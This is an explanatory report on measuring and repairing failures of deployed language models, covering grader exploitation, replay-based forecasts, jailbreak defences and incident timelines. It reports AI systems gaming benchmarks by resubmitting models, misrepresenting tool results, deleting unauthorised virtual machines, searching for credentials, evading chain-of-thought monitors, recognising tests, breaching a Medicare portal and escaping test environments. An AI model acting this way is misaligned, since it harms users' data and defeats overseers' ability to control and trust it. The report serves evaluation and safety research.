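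Training a model against a grader tends to produce replies that exploit the grader's blind spots, because those replies earn a high reward. The developer can then no longer use that grader to confirm that the failure is fixed. A grader's blind spots can also affect training without reinforcement learning, if the developer uses the grader to select training examples. When Kutasov and colleagues filtered transcripts with the preference model that normally supplied rewards in Claude's training, they got worse results than with a specially instructed judge. They believe the preference model had much the same misconceptions as Claude about the situations in the transcripts.

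The remedy is to keep a second grader out of training and use it only for the final check. Chen and colleagues did this in their main experiments. Claude optimised the benchmark scores, and the researchers then audited the results with Petri, scoring the worst behaviour in each conversation from 1 (safe) to 10. For two failures, they audited methods from different points in the benchmark ranking:

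| Model | Deception, audit score | Prompt injection, audit score |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 7.5 | 8.7 |
| Method near the bottom of the ranking | 8.1 | 7.8 |
| Method at the 10th percentile | 7.0 | 5.6 |
| Method near the middle | 5.4 | 2.5 |
| Winning method | 5.7 | 2.1 |

Higher benchmark scores brought real safety gains up to about the middle of the ranking and very little after that. On deception, the lowest-ranked method slightly improved the benchmark score but made the model do worse in the audit. Chen and colleagues point out that four methods per failure are too few to establish a general pattern. The gains may have flattened because the model had begun to exploit the benchmarks, or because the remaining improvements were harder to measure.

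In a later experiment, Chen and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5 repair an early version of Opus 4.8, from before most of its safety training, with the Petri audit as the target. In about 60 hours and with roughly 2,400 training examples, Sonnet 5 closed 65% of the gap on the audit, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8. But Sonnet 5 had tried more than 50 solutions and used the same audit to choose the best one, so the score probably overstates how close the repaired model is to the released one. A new audit with a different judge would be a fairer comparison.

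The second grader should also differ enough from the training grader to make different mistakes. In the main experiments, Claude models did the research, acted as the auditor and judged the results, and in A3, Claude Sonnet 4 judged the replies. Related models may miss the same errors, so it may help to use a grader from another company and to have people label a sample of the new model's replies. If the training grader finds a much larger improvement than the second grader does, the developer should read the replies on which they disagree.

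Even an independent check loses its value if the developer repeats it until the model passes. Chen and colleagues found Claude repeating the benchmarks in this way. Of the 39 proposed methods they classified as cheating, 26 involved resubmitting the same model to try to get a higher score.

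## Replaying real conversations with the next model

A regression evaluation shows how a new model handles conversations in which earlier models failed, but not how often users will run into those failures after release or whether the new model fails in conversations that nobody has collected. Williams and colleagues tested how well OpenAI's Challenging Prompts, which come from past failures, predict live behaviour. They compared them with a deployment simulation, which uses the unreleased model to replay recent real conversations.

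### From old conversations to a forecast

Suppose people are using GPT-5.2 and OpenAI wants to forecast how GPT-5.4 will behave. The procedure has five steps:

1. Pick user messages uniformly at random from recent GPT-5.2 traffic, and keep each conversation up to that message.
2. Have GPT-5.4 write the next reply, under conditions as close to the real product as possible.
3. Search the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has defined yet, and write a grader for any that turn up.
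4. Freeze the graders' instructions and run them on the simulated replies. The share of replies that show a failure is the forecast.
5. After release, run the same graders on real GPT-5.4 traffic and compare the results with the forecasts.

The main study tracked 20 kinds of failure in the Thinking versions of these models, which reason before they answer. In one kind, the model says it is working in the background when it is not, similar to the false reminder in the invented example. The simulation forecast 12.1 such replies per 100,000 for GPT-5.4. The actual rate was 8.3, down from 16.0 for GPT-5.2.

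The simulation replaces only one reply, so GPT-5.4 continues a conversation in which GPT-5.2 wrote the earlier answers. A fault that builds up over many replies by the new model could therefore look rarer than it is. Williams and colleagues tried simulating several turns in preliminary experiments, but this did not meaningfully improve the forecasts.

### How well past failures predict live behaviour

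For nine categories of harmful content, the researchers could compare the simulation with Challenging Prompts across three updates: GPT-5 to GPT-5.1, GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.2, and GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4. In each of the 27 cases, they checked if each method correctly predicted whether the failure would become more or less common. The table adds two rows calculated from their results, one for smaller changes and one for all changes outside extremism.

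| Change in the live rate | Cases | Simulation right | Challenging Prompts right |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 1.5× | 13 | 12 | 7 |
| Smaller | 14 | 8 | 9 |
| All | 27 | 20 | 16 |
| All except extremism | 24 | 17 | 16 |

The simulation did much better on large changes, but three of the 13 large changes involved extremism. Every model passed all the extremism prompts in Challenging Prompts, so that test predicted no change, and the researchers counted each tie as an error. That is reasonable, since the test gave no warning, but a test too easy to separate the models has a different problem from one that predicts the wrong direction. Without extremism, the simulation was right about nine of the ten large changes and Challenging Prompts about seven, and the two methods were almost equally accurate across changes of all sizes.

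The sample is also small. The methods differed on five of the 13 large changes, and the simulation was right each time. If neither method were better, a split that uneven would occur about 6% of the time. Across all 27 cases, the simulation was right in six of the eight disagreements, a split that would occur fairly often by chance.

Before release, a developer knows how large a change the simulation predicts, but not how large the actual change will be. By the published rates, the simulation predicted a change of at least 1.5× in 12 of the 27 cases, and it got the direction right in ten of those. Ten out of 12 is probably a better guide to how far a developer can trust a warning than the 12 out of 13.

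Challenging Prompts sometimes got the direction of a change wrong, which is a more serious error than a tie. Between GPT-5 and GPT-5.1, failures on its test for violent wrongdoing rose from 1.8% to 4.1%, while the live rate fell from 35.2 to 19.7 per 100,000 replies. GPT-5.1 may have been worse at the difficult requests in the set and better at ordinary ones. Both methods missed a rise in disallowed sexual content with GPT-5.2, from 53.0 to 88.7 per 100,000 replies.

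Challenging Prompts are an even poorer guide to how common a failure is. GPT-5.4 failed 16.9% of the violence prompts and only 6.7% of those about sexual content, but in live use the sexual content failures were eight times as common. To turn test scores into forecasts, the researchers fitted a separate formula to each category:

log(live rate) = a · log(test failure rate) + b

The estimates of a and b came from only three earlier models, so the fit could easily be poor. GPT-5.4 passed every prompt about non-violent wrongdoing, and the formula forecast 0.7 failures per 100,000 replies. The simulation forecast 12.0, and the real rate was 11.4. The simulation's forecast was better than the formula's in six of the nine categories.

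These results concern broad categories such as hate and harassment. A narrow regression test, such as one on requests for reminders, may still show reliably whether a particular fix continues to work. But a developer should not use a rising pass rate on past failures to estimate how often users will encounter such failures.

### The forecast that nothing will change

Before release, a developer can also assume that each failure will be as common as it was with the previous model. The simulation did no better overall than this assumption. It was more accurate in 11 of the 20 categories for GPT-5.4, but its average score was slightly worse.

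OpenAI reports that the simulation's median error across the releases was 1.5×, so for a true rate of 10, the forecast would typically be about 15 or 6.7. For GPT-5.4, the published rates give a median error of about 1.5× for both the simulation and the assumption of no change. The forecasts also correlated strongly with the real rates (0.91 on a logarithmic scale), but some failures are more than a hundred times as common as others, so a forecast that merely puts them in the right order will correlate well.

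The average score depends heavily on a few categories. For a forecast p and a real rate q, the penalty per reply is

−[q · ln p + (1 − q) · ln(1 − p)]

A lower penalty is better, and errors in common failures tend to add the most to it. Per 100,000 replies, the simulation's penalty was 100 points higher than the no-change forecast's for fabricated facts and 57 points higher for calculator hacking (fake searches that use the browser as a calculator), but 97 points lower for lying about tools. Over all 20 categories, the simulation's penalty was 65 points higher. Without fabricated facts, it would have been lower than the forecast's.

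However, a developer who forecasts no change will never see in advance that a problem is about to get worse. The simulation had the smaller error in eight of the 11 categories where the live rate changed by at least 1.5×, but in only three of the other nine. Williams and colleagues suggest that the simulation has a fairly constant bias, which matters most when the live rate changes little. A developer could use the previous rate as the default forecast and look closely at categories where the simulation differs widely from it.

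### Revised forecasts and corrected results

The researchers publicly registered their first GPT-5.4 forecasts on 6 March 2026, before the model's release. They then made the simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts, which became the main ones, on 20 April. According to the paper, nobody on the team looked at the live results used for the comparison until 21 April. The main forecasts were therefore made without seeing those results, but too late to inform the decision to release the model. OpenAI's summary calls the predictions pre-registered without mentioning the revision.

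After seeing the results, the team found two mistakes, both of which had favoured the simulation. A coding error had made the Challenging Prompts forecasts look worse than they were. Someone had also entered GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts as 74 per 100,000 instead of 267.7, which weakened the no-change forecast.

| Version | Better than the previous rate | p | Better than Challenging Prompts | p |
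|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 March, before release | 11 of 20 | 0.64 | 7 of 9 | 0.13 |
| 20 April, before the team saw the results | 12 of 20 | 0.20 | 8 of 9 | 0.006 |
| Final, with corrections | 11 of 20 | 0.66 | 6 of 9 | 0.047 |

Each p-value is the probability of an average advantage at least this large if the simulation's gain or loss in each category were equally likely to have gone the other way. Nine categories give 512 patterns of gains and losses, and 24 of them favour the simulation at least as much as the final result does, so the p-value is 24/512, or 0.047. Williams and colleagues say this figure should not count as confirmation, because they corrected the analysis after seeing the outcomes. The evidence from before the release is even weaker.

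The team deserves credit for publishing all three versions, including corrections that made its method look worse. The forecasts and scoring rules are public, so outsiders can check that the team followed its plan, but only OpenAI has the traffic needed to rerun the comparison.

### Known failures that became more common again

OpenAI already knew about all 20 kinds of failure when it measured GPT-5.4, yet 13 of them were more common than with GPT-5.2, some only slightly. The table shows the rates per 100,000 replies for some of the categories with the largest changes:

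| Failure | GPT-5.2 | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |
| Emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Extremism | 0.9 | 1.3 | 4.6 |
| Needless requests for confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |

Calculator hacking first appeared with GPT-5.1, when it was the most common misaligned behaviour in any of the releases studied. It was much rarer with GPT-5.2, then more than tripled with GPT-5.4. The simulation had forecast a fall, and its estimate was off by a factor of 21. Its forecast was far more accurate for lying about tools, where the model misstates what a tool returned or invents a result. That behaviour's rate also tripled, and the simulation predicted it to within 5%.

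OpenAI's October 2025 repair was for ChatGPT's default model, while these figures come from the Thinking models, so the rise in emotional reliance does not show that the repair failed. The comparison with Challenging Prompts left out emotional reliance and mental health, so it cannot show whether OpenAI's test sets for those two categories predict live behaviour.

Hate is a clearer case of a failure that came back within one series of models, and it also shows how a test of past failures can mislead over several releases:

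| Hate | GPT-5 | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failed Challenging Prompts | 11.7% | 15.9% | 2.1% | 5.7% |
| Live failures per 100,000 replies | 11.4 | 38.0 | 17.8 | 39.0 |

The test predicted the direction of every change. But GPT-5.4 failed half as many of the prompts as GPT-5, while its live failure rate was more than three times GPT-5's. A developer looking only at the test would have concluded that the problem was smaller than it had been with GPT-5.

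This may be because OpenAI improved the models mainly on requests like those in the test, or because people started making different requests. The graders may also have misjudged some responses. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) attributes a low score on the hate prompts to requests to translate hateful text, which the company's policies allow. If the grader made the same mistake with real traffic, some of the measured failures would be acceptable translations.

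Williams and colleagues also found that, in a typical category, the rates differed more between weeks under one model than between successive models, although the largest changes came with new models. OpenAI sometimes changes the system prompt or other settings while a model is deployed, which may explain part of this variation. A single low rate after a fix is therefore weak evidence that the fix worked.

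OpenAI's published rates show that a failure can become rare in one version and common in the next, so a developer that stops measuring a failure once its rate has fallen won't notice if it rises again. The rates don't show which repairs OpenAI made between these releases, so readers can't tell from them whether a particular repair lost its effect, was left out of the next model or was outweighed by new training.

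### Where the errors come from

A forecast can be wrong because users behave differently with the new model, or because the simulation differs from the real product. The researchers separated these causes by replaying two sets of conversations with GPT-5.4:

- They replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations and compared the results with its real replies. The model and the conversations were the same, so any systematic difference came from the simulation.
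- They replayed GPT-5.2's conversations and compared the results with the first replay. The model and the simulation were the same, so any systematic difference came from the conversations.

The simulation caused most of the largest errors. If it had reproduced the product perfectly, the largest remaining error would have been about 2.5×. The researchers suspect the main problem was that they generated the replies with different software from ChatGPT's, which they say they have since fixed. The software difference probably also caused them to miss the rise in calculator hacking.

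Removing personal information from the conversations may distort the results. In the GPT-5.5 system card, OpenAI says this step may cause responses to be wrongly flagged as containing fabricated facts, and may affect GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4 differently. The company calls the whole pipeline experimental and says its estimates sometimes have significant biases.

Later forecasts reduce this problem by comparing simulations of the old and new models. If the simulation underestimates harassment by the same proportion for both, the predicted percentage change can still be right. In the GPT-5.6 system card, OpenAI uses this method to forecast that GPT-5.6 Sol will conceal uncertainty 10% less often than GPT-5.5 and misrepresent completed work about 30% less often. These forecasts are tentative because OpenAI accepted a 10% risk of a false alarm in each category and did not correct for testing several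 categories.

OpenAI also found no calculator hacking in the simulated replies of GPT-5.6 Sol. This result is less reassuring because the earlier simulation put the rate for GPT-5.4 at 1.7 when the actual rate was 35.2. The newer simulation is presumably more realistic, but when OpenAI used it to replay GPT-5.5's own traffic, the median error was still 1.5×, and several errors were too large to be chance.

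OpenAI's improvements changed the simulation so much that the company could not fairly compare its GPT-5.5 forecasts with what happened after release. It promised to make such comparisons possible for future system cards. Without them, developers can't tell whether the forecasts were accurate. A developer could avoid the problem by keeping the old version of the simulation and running it alongside the new one.

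### Agents and simulated tools

Replay is harder for agents because their next step depends on the state of other systems. A coding agent may make hundreds of tool calls to read files, run programs and contact servers. By the time of the replay, the files may have changed and some servers may no longer exist. Giving an unreleased model access to the live systems would solve this, but the model could then delete data or leak secrets, which are failures the developer wants to catch before release.

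Williams and colleagues therefore had a second language model write the tools' responses. They tested this on employee sessions with Codex, using GPT-5.4 to simulate the tools while GPT-5.5 did the work. The simulator had four kinds of help:

- the tool calls and results from the original session, including temporary failures;
- a copy of the code as it was at the time, in a closed environment where the simulator could run commands;
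- a searchable collection of tool calls and responses from other sessions;
- read-only access to network services.

If GPT-5.5 made the same call as the original agent, the simulator could return the original result. If GPT-5.5 made a different call, the simulator could run the command on the copy of the code or generate a plausible result from similar calls.

To measure realism, the researchers showed a judge based on GPT-5.4 the start of a session and two endings, one real and one simulated, and asked which was real. The judge wrongly chose the simulated ending 11.6% of the time when the simulator had no help, and 49.5% of the time when it had all four kinds of help, close to the 50% expected from guessing. The judge's low error rate when the simulator had no help shows that it could recognise poor simulations.

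The 49.5% may make the simulator look more realistic than it is. The researchers improved the instructions for the simulator and the judge in alternating rounds, so the simulator may have become tuned to fool this particular judge. Both were also based on GPT-5.4, so they had much the same knowledge. As a more practical check, the researchers replayed GPT-5.4's own sessions with simulated tools. The rates of misaligned behaviour were roughly the same as in the real sessions, within the margin of error.

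Judges chose the simulated version less often for later models, with scores of 47.5% in the published test for GPT-5.5, 42% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 42.6% for GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI used a newer model, GPT-5.6 Sol, as the judge in the last two tests, so the lower scores don't necessarily mean that the simulations got worse.

The forecast from simulated Codex sessions was a useful warning about GPT-5.6 Sol. It showed more serious overreach than with GPT-5.5, and OpenAI saw increases of similar size when it monitored the model's internal use. In one real session, a user had authorised the model to delete three virtual machines. When the model couldn't find them, it chose three others, shut down their active processes and deleted working files without asking. OpenAI released the model because such actions were still rare, and advised users to supervise it during long tasks. Most of the users whose files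 the model deleted had run it without a sandbox, and OpenAI could not have learned from the simulation how many customers would do this.

OpenAI forecast the opposite change for GPT-6 Astra. On 54,218 replayed tasks, a monitor flagged serious misbehaviour 34 times for Astra and 73 times for GPT-5.6 Sol, a difference very unlikely to be due to chance. Serious misbehaviour means actions that a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to, such as disabling a monitoring system. However, Astra searched for passwords and other credentials more often. The monitor relied on the models' chains of thought, and OpenAI found that Astra's contained less incriminating information than those of earlier models. Some of the fall may therefore be due to the monitor missing more misbehaviour.

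### Whether the model recognises the replay

GPT-5.2 labelled almost all the traditional evaluations as tests, but only 5.12% of the simulated conversations, about the same as for real ones (5.38%). Many of the real conversations it mislabelled as tests were from people trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork.

The researchers also looked for signs in GPT-5.2's chain of thought:

| Type of conversation | Reasons about being in an alignment test | Reasons about how someone will grade or monitor it |
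|---|---|---|
| Real use | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Simulation | 0.007% | 0.076% |
| Tests for scheming | 26.80% | 61.87% |
| Tests for reward hacking | 1.20% | 76.03% |

The simulation was much closer to real use than the alignment tests were, though the model mentioned tests even less often in the simulation than in real use. One participant in the discussion under Williams and colleagues' forum post suggested that this is because models often suspect a test when a tool fails or a file has changed unexpectedly, which may happen less often in a simulation without simulated tools. If so, the simulation could also miss some misbehaviour, because the researchers found that unexpected tool failures often lead to misbehaviour.

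The advantage was smaller for GPT-6 Astra. In the replayed Codex tasks, its chain of thought showed awareness of being tested 9.6% of the time, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.76% in the original sessions. OpenAI gives the last comparison less weight because the original sessions came from several models. When OpenAI removed every task in which Astra or Sol had shown such awareness, Astra still had 57% fewer serious flags. This filtering helps, but it cannot remove cases in which a model recognised the test without writing it down.

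The UK's AI Security Institute had a similar problem when it tested Astra in invented cybersecurity tasks with simulated tools. Astra often considered that the environment might not be real, and sometimes correctly pointed out mistakes in the simulation. The institute could not tell how much this affected the model's actions. Starting from a real conversation removes many obvious clues that a test is artificial, but the simulated tools can introduce new ones.

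### Checks with public conversations

Outsiders cannot sample ChatGPT's private traffic, so the researchers also tried WildChat, a public collection of older chats. GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 each wrote new final replies to 100,000 of these conversations. The average error was 2.44×, compared with 1.75× for recent ChatGPT traffic. The WildChat results correctly predicted which of two models would have the lower failure rate 63.9% of the time, which is better than chance but not reliable enough for choosing between them.

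*Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) extended the test to five OpenAI models. The predicted rates had a correlation of 0.65 with the live rates, and 95% of them were within a factor of about 11 of the live rates. Replaying the old conversations with GPT-5.1 produced calculator hacking at a rate similar to the real one, although the models that originally answered them could not have had this habit. An outside evaluator could therefore discover a new failure by using old prompts.

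WildChat was much worse at predicting failures connected with tools and long tasks, such as fabricated facts and misrepresented work. Sheahan and Carroll report errors about 37 times as large for these categories as for the others. This is hard to reconcile with their average error of 3.6× for all misaligned behaviour, since most categories of misaligned behaviour are in the group with the large errors, so the two figures presumably measure error differently. WildChat conversations are also a poor match for agents. In about two thirds of them the user had written at most two messages, and 3% consisted only of a greeting.

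Outsiders usually can't see a model's chain of thought either. When Sheahan and Carroll hid it from the grader, the average error for misaligned behaviour rose from 3.6× to 4.0×. The increase was much larger for concealed uncertainty, where the grader has to determine whether the model left doubts out of its answer.

The public data also lets researchers compare companies. Sheahan and Carroll collected replies to 10,000 WildChat prompts from 15 models from four developers, and had GPT-5.4 judge whether each reply contained anything misaligned. For the 11 models that also had published results from Petri, Anthropic's automated auditing tool, the WildChat and Petri rankings were almost identical. This is surprising because Petri uses invented, high-stakes scenarios, while WildChat consists mostly of ordinary requests. Perhaps both mainly measure common faults such as unsupported claims.

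The judge may also favour models from its own company. An older OpenAI model, o3, produced almost the same ranking, but the two could share that bias. The live rates used to validate WildChat came only from OpenAI's models, so this study doesn't show how well WildChat predicts the behaviour of Claude or Gemini in real use. Other developers could find out by making the same comparison with their own traffic.

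### Rare failures and new uses

For failures rarer than the simulation's limit of about 1 in 200,000 messages, Williams and colleagues suggest sampling more of the conversations in which a failure is likely, then correcting the estimated rate for the oversampling. Suppose a failure happens only in conversations about medicines, which make up 1% of traffic, and occurs once in every 10,000 replies there. Its overall rate is one in a million. A random sample of a million replies would contain one case on average, while a million replies from conversations about medicines would contain about 100. Dividing the failure rate in the medicine conversations by 100 would give the overall rate.

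This would make rare failures much easier to measure, but only if the developer already knows which kinds of conversations tend to contain them. Failures spread thinly over ordinary conversations would be as hard to find as before. OpenAI therefore still uses red-teaming and other targeted tests for rare and severe harms.

Old conversations also can't show how people will use abilities the previous model lacked. A better coding agent may encourage users to give it longer tasks and more access, and a new connection to their email leads to requests that don't appear in earlier conversations. The largest error from changes in the conversations was only about 2.5× for GPT-5.4, but people used that model much as they had used GPT-5.2. The researchers warn that the result may not hold after a bigger change in what a model can do.

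In September 2026, OpenAI launched "dots", agents that stay active and handle a succession of tasks across a user's email, messages and other services. It built new tests for them, including one in which an agent has to work out that its permission for one task doesn't extend to a later one. When OpenAI raised the number of tasks between the two from five to ten, the share of runs with moderately serious violations rose from 8.6% to 19.7%. A developer launching a product like this has little real traffic to replay, so its first tests have to be based on guesses about how people will use the product.

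## Stopgaps and the time to a lasting fix

Some failures will reach users whatever tests a developer runs, so it matters how quickly the developer can limit and then repair them. Four delays are worth measuring separately:

- **Detection:** from the release of the faulty version until the developer notices the failure.
- **Stopgap:** from then until a quick measure limits the failure.
- **Repair:** from the stopgap until a lasting fix, often a retrained model, reaches users.
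- **Test:** from the incident until a regression evaluation checks later releases for it.

The delay in writing a test overlaps with the other delays. A developer who can reproduce a failure can write the test the same day, possibly months before a repaired model is ready.

### How the delays add up

The number of failures users encounter is traffic × prevalence × duration. Suppose the hypothetical assistant that promises reminders gives 50 million replies a day. At a prevalence of 40 per 100,000 replies, it makes 20,000 false promises a day. Changing the system prompt cuts this to 5,000.

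| Period | Days | False promises per day | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the developer notices | 10 | 20,000 | 200,000 |
| Until the stopgap | 1 | 20,000 | 20,000 |
| Until the retrained model | 60 | 5,000 | 300,000 |

More than half of the false promises happen after the stopgap is in place. Halving the time to detection would prevent 100,000 of them, and halving the time to the retrained model would prevent 150,000. A stopgap that removed 90% of the failures instead of 75% would prevent 180,000. This ranking depends on the numbers. If nobody noticed the failure for two months, for example, faster detection would prevent the most.

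A developer can also release a new version to fewer users at first. If only 5% of users had it for the first ten days, it would make 10,000 false promises in that period instead of 200,000. But 1,000 false promises a day would also produce fewer complaints, so the developer might take longer to notice the problem. After the Claude Code complaints, Anthropic promised gradual rollouts and a waiting period for any change that might make the model less intelligent.

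This calculation counts every failure equally. That is reasonable for missed reminders, but not for an agent that might delete someone's files, because even one failure before the stopgap is in place can be serious.

### What each stopgap can do

The speeds in this table are rough judgments, except for the GPT-4o rollback.

| Stopgap | Speed | Reach | Side effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rollback | About a day for GPT-4o | Everything the update introduced | Loses the update's improvements and brings back older faults |
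| Changed system prompt | Hours | Products that use that prompt | Can make other answers worse |
| Routing to another model | Hours, if a router exists | Conversations the router recognises | Tone and abilities may change mid-conversation |
| Added classifier | Longer, because it needs examples and training | Messages or replies it recognises | Blocks some harmless requests |
| Withdrawn feature | Hours | Everything that depends on the feature | Users lose the feature, and the fault may remain elsewhere |

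A rollback fixes a fault only if an earlier version lacks it. The GPT-4o version that OpenAI restored was also sycophantic, according to employees. Mentions of goblins had increased over several releases, so OpenAI would have had to give up months of improvements to remove them by rollback.

Changing the system prompt is faster, and OpenAI did this for GPT-4o the night before it began the rollback. But a prompt change can cause a new failure. The length limit that made Claude Code worse was a quick remedy for Opus 4.7's wordiness, which Anthropic also addressed through training and interface changes. The limit did far more damage than Anthropic had expected, and it also affected Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, although Anthropic had written it for Opus 4.7. The company has since promised to run a broad set of evaluations on each model for every change to Claude Code's system prompt, and has told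 its developers to apply model-specific instructions only to the model concerned.

Routing and classifiers help only when they detect the problem. If a router catches 80% of the risky conversations and the second model fails a quarter as often as the first, failures fall by 60%. They would fall by 80% only if the second model never failed.

An added layer can also introduce its own errors. The safety notes that OpenAI introduced in 2026, which carry warning signs from one ChatGPT conversation to the next, scored 4.93 out of 5 for relevance but only 4.34 for factual accuracy in more than 4,000 evaluations. A wrong note could make the model needlessly cautious with someone who is not at risk. To reduce this risk, OpenAI keeps the notes for a limited time and uses them only for serious safety concerns. It combined the notes with new training, so they are more than a stopgap. OpenAI doesn't say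 when it first noticed the problem, so we don't know how long the fix took.

### Adapting a defence from a few examples

Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024), in *Rapid Response*, measured how well five defences against jailbreaks adapt after seeing very few attacks. They gave each defence one or a few successful examples of each of six types of jailbreak. A language model then wrote about 1,000 variations on each type, and the researchers used these to adapt the defences.

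The best defence was a classifier that checks the user's message before the chat model answers. Given one example of each type of attack, it cut the success rate of new attacks of the same types by an average of 99.6% over three chat models, and that of altered versions by an average of 93.6%.

When the researchers trained the classifier only on the original examples, about 12% of all attacks still succeeded, compared with about 1.3% when they used all the generated variations. A simpler defence, which blocked messages containing certain text patterns, also worked well against attacks of the same type but much less well against altered ones.

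The classifier barely increased refusals of harmless requests. However, the harmless requests in training and testing both came from WildChat, and Peng and colleagues acknowledge that this probably helped keep such refusals low. A developer whose users ask different things might see more of them.

Despite its title, the study measures the response in examples rather than hours. It also assumes that the developer can recognise a successful jailbreak afterwards, so it does not measure the time to detection. Peng and colleagues warn that rapid response may not be enough when a single reply can cause substantial harm. Rapid response works better when an attacker needs many exchanges, or when people try a new jailbreak on minor requests first, because the developer then has time to react.

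It is also unclear how much the method would help with failures that aren't attacks, such as flattery. A jailbreak often has recognisable features, but a person who asks for an opinion on a business plan writes much the same message whether or not the model flatters them. A classifier would have to check the replies instead, which is harder while the user is already reading them. Peng and colleagues chose to check users' messages partly for this reason.

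A3, a later repair tool, also starts from a single example, but it retrains the model instead of adding a classifier. It too worked best on cases similar to the ones it had generated.

### Grok and its old instructions

xAI's chatbot Grok posted antisemitic replies and praise of Hitler on X in July 2025. In xAI's account, the cause was a change to the instructions, and part of the remedy was another such change.

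According to xAI's statement, quoted by Engadget, an update to the surrounding code went live at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July and unexpectedly restored a set of old instructions. They stayed live for 16 hours, until about 3 p.m. the next day. xAI then withdrew the feature. Storyboard18's *Elon Musk’s xAI apologizes after Grok chatbot posts antisemitic, extremist content* reports that the company froze Grok's account on X, but users could still talk to Grok privately. The account returned on 12 July, according to Dataconomy (2025).

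For the lasting fix, xAI removed the old code, restructured the system and published a new system prompt. The code had to change because it had let the old instructions in. If xAI had only written a better prompt, a later update might have brought those instructions back.

Elon Musk, who owns xAI, had offered a different explanation on 9 July, writing that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts" and therefore easy to manipulate. The two explanations are compatible, since one of the old instructions told Grok to match the tone of the post it was answering. But PolitiFact notes that xAI had changed Grok's public instructions over the 4 July weekend, a few days before the faulty update. xAI says it tested the effect of individual lines, but outsiders would need those results to judge whether the weekend's changes contributed.

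Publishing the prompt makes such checks easier, but it was not enough here. Grok's instructions were already public, and the old lines apparently came in through the code. Outsiders who read a published prompt may not know everything the software adds to it.

PolitiFact also lists two earlier incidents. In February, users found instructions that kept Grok from naming Musk in answers about who spreads misinformation, and in May, Grok brought up "white genocide" in South Africa without being asked. A developer can change an instruction within hours, without a training run. This makes prompt changes useful in an emergency, but it also means an untested change can reach every user just as quickly.

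### The delays compared

The table gives the dates for these cases. Day numbers count from the start of each failure, and "unknown" marks a delay that cannot be calculated. The last two rows concern agents the companies ran internally, so the table gives only the detection dates.

| Failure | Start | Noticed | Stopgap | Lasting fix | Test for later releases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o flattery | 24 April 2025 | By day 3 | Prompt on day 3, rollback from day 4 | Day 105, with GPT-5 | By day 105, exact date unknown |
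| Grok's offensive posts | 7 July 2025 | Within 16 hours | Replies paused on day 1 | By day 5 | Unknown |
| Goblins | By November 2025 | November 2025 | Personality withdrawn in mid-March 2026, prompt line in Codex by April | Unknown | Unknown |
| Claude Code, lower effort | 4 March 2026 | Unknown | Clearer settings, date unknown | Day 34 | Unknown |
| Claude Code, deleted reasoning | 26 March 2026 | Unknown | None reported | Day 15 | Unknown |
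| Claude Code, length limit | 16 April 2026 | Unknown | None needed | Day 4 | Broader tests promised on 23 April |
| OpenAI agent on a Medicare portal | 19 June 2026 | By day 54 | – | – | – |
| Claude models in outside systems | April 2026 | By 30 July | – | – | – |

Developers repaired software, settings and prompts within about five weeks, but faults in the weights took much longer to fix. OpenAI released GPT-5 105 days after it first rolled out the flattering GPT-4o. At least five months after it first saw the goblins, it had still not reported on a model trained without what caused them.

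A repair may have to wait for the next training run. GPT-5.5 inherited the goblins because its training had begun before OpenAI found the cause. Suppose a developer starts training a new model every 90 days, and each model reaches users 120 days after its training starts. If the developer finds the cause of a failure the day before a run starts, users get the repair 121 days later, but if it finds the cause the day after, users wait 209 days. Retraining an existing model would be quicker, but could damage its other behaviour.

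However, some of the delays came from decisions rather than technical difficulty. Anthropic could have changed Claude Code's default effort back at any time, but it had chosen that setting deliberately, and most of the 34-day delay was the time it took to change its mind.

The detection times for Claude Code are hard to reconstruct. Anthropic says it needed more than a week to find and confirm the cause of the deleted reasoning. If that period began when engineers started looking, they must have started by about 3 April, at most eight days after the bug appeared. But complaints about the lower effort setting had begun earlier, so the engineers may already have been investigating when it appeared.

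The test column has the largest gaps. OpenAI announced on 2 May 2025 that it was adding sycophancy evaluations to its release process, but did not say when they would be in place. The GPT-5 system card reported results from such an evaluation on 7 August, though OpenAI may have been using it for months by then. The goblin investigation produced new tools for auditing a model's behaviour, but OpenAI does not mention a permanent test for creature words. Anthropic's list of improvements includes broader evaluations but no test that leaves a session idle for an hour.

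These cases probably make developers look faster than they usually are. The table includes only failures that somebody noticed and whose dates the developer or journalists published. It leaves out failures that nobody has found yet, which have the longest detection delays.

### Two slow detections in 2026

An agent working inside a company has no customers to report its failures. On 19 June 2026, Australian time, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending gained unauthorised access to a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The agent was internal and lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models, so the incident was not strictly a deployment failure.

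The Australian government found out about the breach 83 days after it happened, according to documents tabled in parliament. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, 54 days after the breach, following a retrospective review of billions of training and evaluation runs. OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for the portal, 29 days later, on 10 September.

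The government was slow too. The email went unread for almost 36 hours, and the prime minister's office heard about the incident only nine days after the email arrived. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese criticised OpenAI's delay and said investigators would also examine why government systems had missed the breach, according to Jose and Thomas (2026), in *Albanese calls OpenAI agent’s Medicare breach ‘unacceptable’*. The portal held aggregated statistics, and OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records. The harm therefore seems to have been limited, but not because anyone detected the breach quickly.

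Anthropic disclosed a similar problem that July. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* recounts that Claude models had left their test environments and entered the systems of three outside organisations. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) dates the earliest incidents to April, so at least three months passed before the public heard of them. Anthropic may have detected them sooner.

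### Deadlines for reporting

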